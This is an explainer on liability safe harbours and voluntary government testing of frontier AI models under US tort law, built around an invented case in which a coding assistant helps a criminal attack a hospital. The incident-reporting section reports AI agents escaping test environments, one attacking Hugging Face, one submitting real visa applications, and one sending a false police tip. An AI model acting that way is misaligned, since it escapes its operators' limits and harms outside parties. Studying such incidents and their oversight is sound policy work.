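# Voluntary government testing and liability safe harbours for AI developers

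## What is a liability safe harbour, and what could an AI developer be sued for?

A liability safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from certain legal claims if they meet stated conditions. Legislatures use them to encourage conduct that they cannot or would rather not require. In AI policy, that conduct is often safety testing. A company lets a government body or an independent assessor examine its model, and in return gets some protection if the model later causes harm and someone sues. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises a panel discussion, lists safe harbours among six tools for governing AI, along with courts and sector-specific rules.

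The value of such protection depends on what a lawsuit would look like without it. Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains AI models, builds a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Before release, it voluntarily lets a government office, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, test whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The testers report that the model will write working attack code for a user who gets round its safeguards. The developer strengthens the safeguards and releases the model. A software firm then builds the model into a coding assistant and sells it. That firm is a deployer, a company or professional that uses a model in its own work or in a product for others. A year later, a criminal uses the assistant to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers. The shutdown delays a patient's treatment,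 leaving her with lasting injuries, and she sues the developer.

Writers on AI also use "safe harbour" to mean protection for outside researchers who probe models for flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes AI companies suspending the accounts of good-faith researchers, and researchers who fear being sued for breaking a company's terms of service. It asks developers to promise not to punish such work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar protection for auditors, "while avoiding a liability gap". These protections would not give a developer a defence against people harmed by its systems. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, a number of the commenters quoted wanted protection for researchers, while some doubted that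 AI companies should have any for harm connected with their systems.

### Negligence

The patient's claim falls under tort law, under which people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that tort liability applies by default "unless a law explicitly says otherwise", and that no such law covers software in general.

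In the 2026 law-review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. According to an explainer in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, the claimant in a negligence claim must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, factual and proximate cause, and an injury. She must show that her account is more likely true than not.

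The patient should have little trouble establishing a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company must take reasonable care not to injure anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, so it makes no difference that she never bought or used the model. If the attack had caused her only financial loss or only distress, rather than physical injury, she would probably have no claim in negligence, because courts recognise a duty to avoid those losses only in narrow circumstances.

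Breach means that the developer fell below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable company in its position would take. California judges tell jurors that negligence is "failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to oneself or to others", and leave them to decide what a careful person would have done. In AI cases, the parties soon argue about testing. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that its maker, OpenAI, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. OpenAI answered that the model "passed that testing". Ramakrishnan found no developer that had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

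In the invented case, the developer would therefore offer the government's report as proof of care, while the patient would use it to show that the developer knew how the safeguards could fail. That knowledge might also expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when conduct is especially blameworthy. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, call candour about risk "good for safety but terrible for litigation".

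Getting the evidence costs money, so a claimant may settle for little or give up before obtaining it. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is plainly wrong. The proposal, which is not yet law, would be easier to apply to a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself than to a coding assistant that did what a criminal asked.

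Causation is probably the hardest step. The developer's carelessness itself must have led to the injury, so it is not enough to prove that the developer was careless and that its model played a part. If the patient proves that a reasonable developer would have tested for another month, she must still show that the extra month would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard that would have stopped this attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this link will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque, and he prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance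 of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

That reply is more convincing when everyone agrees which model was involved than when nobody knows. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The problem is worse if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone can then run the model privately and no company keeps a log.

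The criminal's involvement also complicates causation. Courts tend to hold that a third person's misuse breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Here the developer had a government report about exactly this misuse, and AI companies have warned of it in public for years. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability undesirable, and states could divide over AI in the same way. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued to a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning. In California, a 2025 statute stops defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

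### Defective products and missing warnings

If the patient persuades the court that the model is a product, she can also bring a product liability claim, which requires her to prove different things. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, recognises manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the seller is liable even if it took "all possible care", in the wording reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. Ramakrishnan doubts that this will often fit AI, because a model's flaws usually affect the whole product line.

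A design defect is the more likely ground for a claim. According to a summary on vLex, the Restatement requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. For the patient, that might be a stricter filter on requests for attack code. One version of the California test is more favourable to her. She must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

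A developer could test with great care, find no problems, and still lose a design claim, because jurors in such a claim judge the finished product. In a negligence claim they judge how the developer behaved, which includes any testing before release.

Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, although a federal trial court in Florida has treated an AI chatbot as one. Product liability law also covers only sale or distribution, and submitting a model for testing can itself create a risk that involves neither. If a developer carelessly shipped its model weights to a government laboratory for classified testing, and a foreign adversary intercepted them and used them to kill, the victims would have to sue in negligence because nobody had sold or distributed anything.

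A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not warn those who needed to know. The patient would struggle to say whom a warning would have helped, because the criminal did not need one and the patient herself never used the product. Her best answer is the deployer, which might have blocked certain requests if the developer had told it what the government testers found. She would then need to show that the deployer would have acted on the warning, though many courts help claimants with a "heeding presumption", which assumes that people follow adequate warnings.

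The deployer may also be sued. Product liability law covers commercial sellers throughout the chain of distribution, and VandeHei and Allen expect companies that release powerful AI agents to face heavy penalties even when they meant no harm. How to divide liability between developers and deployers is disputed. In comments that NTIA collected, Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI, and Salesforce argued that its customers, as deployers, know best what risks the affected people face. Both companies sell AI to other businesses, and both positions would reduce their own liability.

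### Deception, and the difference between a lawsuit and a fine

Under consumer-protection statutes, a private claimant typically has to prove a misleading statement or unfair practice and a resulting loss, but not that the product was dangerous. The details vary by state. Suppose the developer had advertised its model as "government approved" when the government had only tested it. The deployer, which may have bought access because of that claim, would have a better case than the patient, who never saw it.

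Public agencies also enforce this kind of law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, took action against sellers of phone apps that claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. In other cases it has made companies destroy algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. Regulatory liability is the risk that an agency or attorney general will seek a penalty or an order. A fine normally goes to the state, whereas damages from a tort suit go to the patient. Regulators can also set rules and check products before any harm occurs, while tort suits come afterwards and, as another Lawfare article puts it, work in "a decentralized manner" through the people harmed.

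Protection from regulatory penalties may not shield a developer from private lawsuits, and a bar on private lawsuits may leave every regulator free to act. For example, a legislature might provide that any developer who follows a recognised safety standard has complied with its AI statute. The attorney general could then no longer fine that developer under the statute, but the patient could still sue. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding tort liability, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. If the developer breaks a safety statute, however, a court will often treat that as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

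### Forms of protection, from weakest to strongest

A legislature that wanted to reward the developer in the invented case for taking the test could choose from several forms of protection.

| Form of protection | How it works | What changes for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence | The developer may tell the jury that it took the test. | Very little. She argues that a careful company would have done more, and the jury decides. |
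| Rebuttable presumption | The court must assume that the developer took reasonable care until she proves the contrary. | She needs evidence of carelessness, most likely from the developer's own files. |
| Affirmative defence | The developer defeats the claim by proving that it met the statute's conditions. | If it proves them she loses, even if a careful company would have done more. |
| Cap on damages | The claim goes ahead, but the court may not award more than a fixed sum. | With losses of $10 million and a cap of $1 million, she bears $9 million herself. |
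| Preemption | Federal law displaces claims under state law. | The judge dismisses the claims that federal law displaces. She keeps the rest, and any remedy that Congress provides. |
| Immunity | The statute bars the claim altogether. | She recovers nothing from the developer, however careless it was, unless the statute has an exception. |

Developers mostly have the weakest protection already, because courts generally admit evidence of precautions without a special statute. A presumption of reasonable care may also add less than it appears to, because a patient suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would protect developers more if the statute required stronger proof than the usual "more likely than not", or if it also covered design claims of the kind California allows, in which the developer would otherwise have to justify its product.

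How well an affirmative defence protects a developer depends almost entirely on what the developer must prove. If it need only prove that it submitted to a test, it will almost always win. If it must also prove that it fixed what the testers found, the parties will argue over whether its new safeguards were good enough, much as they would have in a negligence case.

A cap on liability is hard to rank against other safe harbours because its effect depends on the size and number of claims. It would not affect a claimant with small losses, whereas an affirmative defence could leave her with nothing. But if a developer faces thousands of claims from one incident, a cap on the total could protect it more than a defence it has to prove in each case.

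Preemption and immunity differ from the other protections because a judge can often decide them at the outset, before the developer has to hand over internal documents. Most viable tort claims settle, and a claimant who may never see those documents has little to bargain with. The best-known American example of such protection for technology companies is Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. VandeHei and Allen think it probably does not cover what a chatbot itself produces.

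A safe harbour for the developer alone would also leave the patient free to sue the deployer, which may have less money and will usually know less about the model.

### Tested, passed, certified

Each of these protections needs a trigger, and people use "tested" loosely. A model has been tested once somebody has examined it, whatever they found. It can pass only if the test has a pass mark, and an evaluation of dangerous capabilities may have no pass mark and simply describe what the model can do. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, although the testers' main finding was a weakness.

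Certification goes further, because it requires an authorised body to formally find that a product or company meets a written standard. Following a standard, by contrast, concerns what a company does from day to day, and a company may claim to follow a standard without anyone having checked.

An audit need not lead to a certificate, but it examines more than a test of a model does. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, an outside party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that testing a model in isolation cannot support every claim about safety, because risk also arises from a company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies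 heavily on what the company chooses to tell the auditor. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

If a legislature offered strong legal protection in return for a shallow examination, developers would have good reason to choose a shallow one. The Future Society, a policy organisation, described this to NTIA as "liability-washing", meaning commissioning an outside audit with the ulterior aim of escaping liability.

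Findings also go out of date. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. In the invented case, a year passed between the test and the attack, and the deployer had since built its own product around the model. Unless the statute specified which version its protection covered, the patient's lawyers could argue that the government had never tested the system the criminal used.

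## What do developers agree to when a government tests their models, and what do they get in return?

Since 2024, the US government has announced testing agreements with five AI developers. The published terms offer those developers expert feedback and some goodwill in Washington, but no protection from lawsuits. The government has come closest to offering such protection in a White House memo of 7 December 2026, which directs federal agencies to look for ways to ease liability for companies that report cyber threats. The memo offers developers nothing merely for letting the government test their models.

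### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first agreements were memoranda of understanding that Anthropic and OpenAI each signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute was an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, which announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart.

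At the time, developers were also subject to a testing requirement that President Biden had imposed under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence (Ball and Frazier, *Kicking the Tires*, 2026). President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. The institute became CAISI the same year, and federal testing of frontier models then depended on developers' consent.

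On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which terms had changed, but it described the purpose differently. It had written mostly about safety research in 2024, but now it wrote about national security and wanted the government to understand what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors.

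That change limits what a test could prove in court. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid shows little about whether a chatbot is safe for a depressed teenager, so the result would be of little use to a developer facing a claim like the Raine family's. It would be more relevant to the hospital patient's case, which concerns a cyberattack.

NIST did not mention liability in either announcement. Even if the agreements promised protection, the promise would bind only the government and the developer, and neither could give up the injured patient's claim for her. The government could promise to reimburse a developer for any damages it had to pay, but federal agencies generally cannot make such open-ended promises unless Congress authorises them. A legislature could also attach protection to the agreements by statute, as Illinois's SB 3444 would have done by granting immunity.

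### How a test runs

The developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release. According to NIST, developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about whether it is able to. With the safeguards reduced or removed, they can estimate what the model would do for a criminal who had got round them.

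For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Ball and Frazier report that in the test, the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people about 20 hours.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed complicates any later lawsuit. If the government found that this version could write working attack code, a plaintiff could not use that finding as proof that the released model would do so. The developer could use the test as proof that its safeguards worked only if the testers had also examined them.

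Evaluators from several parts of government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from different agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods that a company's own staff would not normally have. The agreements also cover assessments after release, which could keep findings up to date, though NIST did not commit CAISI to retesting a model whenever its developer changes it.

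The public learns little about most of these tests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST's announcement gave only the total. The American and British institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, but neither of NIST's announcements commits the government to publishing anything. The patient might therefore not learn about a test until her lawyers obtained the developer's files.

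### The June 2026 order and the August framework

In spring 2026, the Trump administration considered a review system that would give the government first access to new frontier models. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could impose one. They thought the Defense Production Act was the most plausible basis, but that forcing a developer to hand over a model did not fit neatly under any of its main parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III supports the production of critical materials with grants and loan guarantees. Title VII includes a power to gather information from companies, for example by inspecting their records.

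The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes the power to demand information more seriously, because the Biden administration had already used the Act to make developers report on their models to the Commerce Department. Demanding the models themselves would go further than requiring information about them.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept testing voluntary. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a framework under which developers could offer models for review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, decides whether a model's abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no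 deadline for an answer, and entitles developers to see results only "as appropriate". A developer that disagreed would have little chance of challenging the decision.

A participating developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It may also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the government's access period comes before the release to partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

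The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers can decline them. Officials finished the testing framework on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, cites a White House official as saying that talks on the next steps were under way.

By November, the NSA and CAISI were doing the testing, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the website of the software company Emergent. Emergent calls CAISI the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which would fit the administration's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but no official source cited here confirms that name.

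### Does any clause limit liability?

The order's central finding, that a model is a covered frontier model, would probably help a claimant more than a developer, because it means the NSA's director considers the model unusually capable of cyberattacks. Like the testers' report in the hospital case, the finding would be evidence of what the developer knew, and the developer could not cite it as evidence of safety.

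The terms on early access protect the developer's property. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the conditions, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. These conditions restrict what officials may do with the model, but not what the patient may claim. A confidentiality promise between a company and an agency also does not normally excuse the company from a court order to hand over relevant documents.

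The clause on trusted partners determines who gets the model early, but not who is liable if one of them leaks it. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where developers and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Wilson Sonsini describes participation as voluntary and expects its value to depend on information-sharing rules that agencies have yet to write. The firm identifies no legal protection for those who join.

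Under another clause, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Developers wanted that assurance, but it also means they cannot argue in court that the government approved a model, because the order gives the government no power to approve one.

The order's criminal provisions tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* concludes that these provisions create no new structure of criminal liability, and that the order places no immediate regulatory duties on developers. The provisions might make the hospital's attacker more likely to go to prison, but they would not change the patient's claim against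 the developer.

The president could not have removed that claim by executive order. An executive order directs federal agencies. To displace a state's tort law, the federal government generally needs an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The officials who wrote the August framework had only the power the order gave them, so they could not remove the claim either.

### The accord and the demand for incident reports

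Over the summer of 2026, public attention shifted from the capabilities models showed in tests to their actions outside them. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late. They disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them.

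In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Six frontier developers signed, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Emergent describes the accord as nonbinding and says it endorsed independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

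The accord creates a moral obligation that no court enforces, and it gives developers no legal defence. It may slightly increase their legal risk. If a company tells the public that it accepts independent audits and then refuses them, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive.

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to advance the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

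Its first public demand came a few days before that meeting. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but searched for the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

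The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which cites the news site Axios. The task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. The government might find a better legal basis for this demand than for compulsory testing, because an incident report is closer to the business information that Title VII of the Defense Production Act covers. But it would have been hard to identify which law a company had broken by staying silent in October.

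On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses. They say developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and write a report before restarting the system.

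A company that followed this guidance would be giving claimants much of their case against it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew, all of which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want. Reporting late also carries risks. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

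### The advice to limit regulatory liability

Emergent says that on 14 November the task force announced its advice that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that members met on 12 November and discussed options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". They separately discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. Reuters mentions neither a 12-month period nor a limit on AI companies' liability.

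The Reuters account of that meeting is safer to rely on, since Emergent contradicts itself on the date. Agencies may have received informal advice in November that Reuters did not hear about. The memo of 7 December is firmer evidence of a policy.

In that memo, the White House told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity reporting and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Under the memo, agencies should also propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing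 the flaws they report.

Stan describes the 12 months as the period in which agencies should encourage reporting. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat* (2026) presents the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information and was due to expire in December. Neither account describes an amnesty, or any other protection that a company could rely on from the day of the memo, because an agency would first have to change its own policy.

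The memo does not appear to protect companies directly from private lawsuits. Stan writes that a company might gain protection from "legal exposure" arising from an incident, which could include such lawsuits, but the White House addressed the memo to agencies and asked them to use their existing powers. An agency can decide not to seek a fine, or promise not to use a voluntary report as evidence in its own enforcement, but it ordinarily cannot dismiss a patient's negligence claim in a state court. State attorneys general do not answer to the White House, so they could still enforce their states' consumer-protection laws.

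The memo's value to AI developers is also uncertain because it concerns cybersecurity. Clayton addressed it to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", which is broad enough to include an AI company. If hackers stole a developer's model weights, the memo would easily cover the developer's report. It fits the visa applications less well, because nobody had attacked Anthropic and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. In the agencies' October guidance, a control incident originates from an AI system and a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information, so an agent breaking into another company's computers would count as both.

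### The British arrangement

British testing also depends on consent. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than a regulator, and no statute gives it power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Developers give it access to their models, often before release, and it shares its findings with them.

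At its launch, the institute said it did not aim to designate any AI system as "safe". A British developer is therefore in much the same position as an American one. It gets an expert opinion on some of its model's capabilities, but no certificate that the model is safe.

The American and British schemes differ mainly in who judges the model. Under the June order, the head of an American intelligence agency applies a classified standard. The British institute is part of a civilian department and published its findings on Mythos. Publishing findings lets deployers and potential victims learn of a danger.

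### What developers gain, and what lawyers doubt

The testers' findings are probably the most useful thing a developer receives. A company that learns of a weakness before release can fix it before anyone gets hurt, which also prevents a lawsuit. This benefit is smaller if officials classify the result. The June order allows them to decide that sharing everything is not "appropriate", and a developer cannot fix or warn about a danger it does not know about.

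Early access may also help potential victims of cyberattacks. Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release and pass any serious cyber findings to CISA. If CISA's director judged that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and companies find and fix their vulnerabilities. In the invented case, the hospital might have fixed the vulnerability that the criminal used. The proposal would not give developers immunity, but fewer people would have a reason to sue them.

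Ball and Frazier think developers would agree to testing mainly for political reasons. A company that skipped testing before a wave of cyberattacks would face terrible headlines, especially if the attacks came just before an election. Cooperation might also persuade the government not to make testing compulsory. They warn that developers will stop cooperating if the information they share leaks. They want CISA to handle this information as carefully as it handles security researchers' reports of software flaws.

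Access to government business is a more speculative benefit. Neither NIST's announcements nor the law firms' accounts of the June order describe any preference in federal contracts for developers that accept testing. However, the order directs CISA to help federal, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Wilson Sonsini thinks operators might be able to get such models through the government. A developer whose model the NSA has already examined would have an advantage in that market, though CISA had not yet written the guidance when the firm published its analysis.

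Lawyers weigh these benefits against some drawbacks. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the exchange offers developers enough to make the order effective. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to examine how much access they are giving and what safeguards apply while officials hold the model. The firm also warns that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that volunteered for review could then need a licence to sell the model abroad.

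The government may have offered so little because developers were already cooperating. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as largely an expansion of existing industry practice to more federal agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted testing in 2024 without any published promise of legal protection, and three more companies did so in May 2026. Unless developers start to refuse, the administration has little reason to ask Congress to protect them from lawsuits in exchange for testing.

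## Does having been tested help or hurt a developer in court?

Under general American tort law, a government test usually helps a developer that acts on the findings and hurts one that ignores them. No American court appears to have decided an AI case based on a voluntary government test, so the best guides are older rulings about ships, cars, asbestos and aircraft, and a few early decisions about chatbots.

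The question matters more now because the Trump administration is relying on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But courts have set few precedents on how careful developers have to be.

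### Compliance with a standard

Obeying a safety statute is evidence of care but not a complete defence, whereas breaking one can establish negligence. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a defendant that broke a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the claimant. Similarly, in product liability law, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation covers, but compliance is only something for the jury to consider. States differ on the details. In California, for example, breaking a statute creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut.

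Voluntary testing does not fit this scheme well. A developer that declines a test breaks no law, so the patient in the hospital case could not use the refusal to establish fault automatically. Taking the test does not amount to meeting a standard either, since the test may have no pass mark. Some states have strengthened the compliance defence by statute. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met mandatory federal safety standards for the risk that caused the injury. A voluntary test would rarely qualify under such statutes. California's SB 813 addresses the question of evidence for AI specifically.

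A voluntary test is closer to an industry custom, which courts also treat only as evidence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter in harbour. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

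The patient could use Hand's reasoning against a developer that did what its competitors did. If the developer had declined testing, she could argue instead that it departed from custom, which is evidence of negligence when the departure adds to the risk. Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. That may be too few to prove a custom, though they make up much of a small industry.

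### Proof of what the developer knew

When jurors decide whether a company took reasonable care, they weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how much it would have cost to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

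Suppose the government testers got working attack code from the model in 30 of 100 attempts, and an extra filter costing $3 million a year would have cut this to 2. If ten criminals each tried once a year, and each success caused $2 million of damage, the expected damage would be $6 million a year without the filter and $400,000 with it. Leaving out the filter looks careless, because it would prevent $5.6 million of damage a year for $3 million. The developer could dispute every figure, especially the number of criminals, but without the test the plaintiff would have no success rate to start from.

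The report would also help the patient with a failure-to-warn claim, though refusing tests does not protect a company from one. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products in proportion to the danger. However, many courts do not accept failure to test as a separate claim, so she would still have to prove causation.

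Testing after release can create a new duty to warn customers. Many states require a seller to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers after the sale, if it can identify and reach them. A developer usually knows which companies pay for access to its model, so it would struggle to argue that it could not reach them. If CAISI finds a new weakness in a model already on the market, the developer may have to warn those companies, even if it did nothing wrong before release.

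A bad test result is most dangerous for a developer when the claimant seeks punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy severely burned in a Ford Pinto fire. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge reduced. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and the company had put off cheap design fixes.

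California now requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. Where the claim rests on conscious disregard for safety, an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have known of the danger. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing redacted audit reports and giving the full versions to boards and executives. That is sensible management, but it gives the findings to the people whose knowledge matters most for punitive damages. Directors who read the report and order a repair have little to fear, since the repair is good evidence that they did not disregard the danger.

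NTIA expected information from audits and tests to help victims understand what caused their injuries and to help companies learn which processes they could defend in court.

### Who can obtain the report

The patient's lawyers would ask the developer for its copy. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company cannot refuse simply because a document contains trade secrets. The judge will usually issue a protective order that lets the lawyers and their experts read the document but not publish it. Courts can move quickly. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a case in which a woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, and a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within eight days of her filing the suit.

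Getting the report from the government is harder. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified material and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. CAISI could probably withhold most of what a developer gives it. It would have a weaker argument for withholding its own analysis, because the exemption covers information the government obtains from someone else. The patient could also subpoena the agency, but federal agencies have rules that bar employees from handing over documents without permission, and a state judge cannot override those rules.

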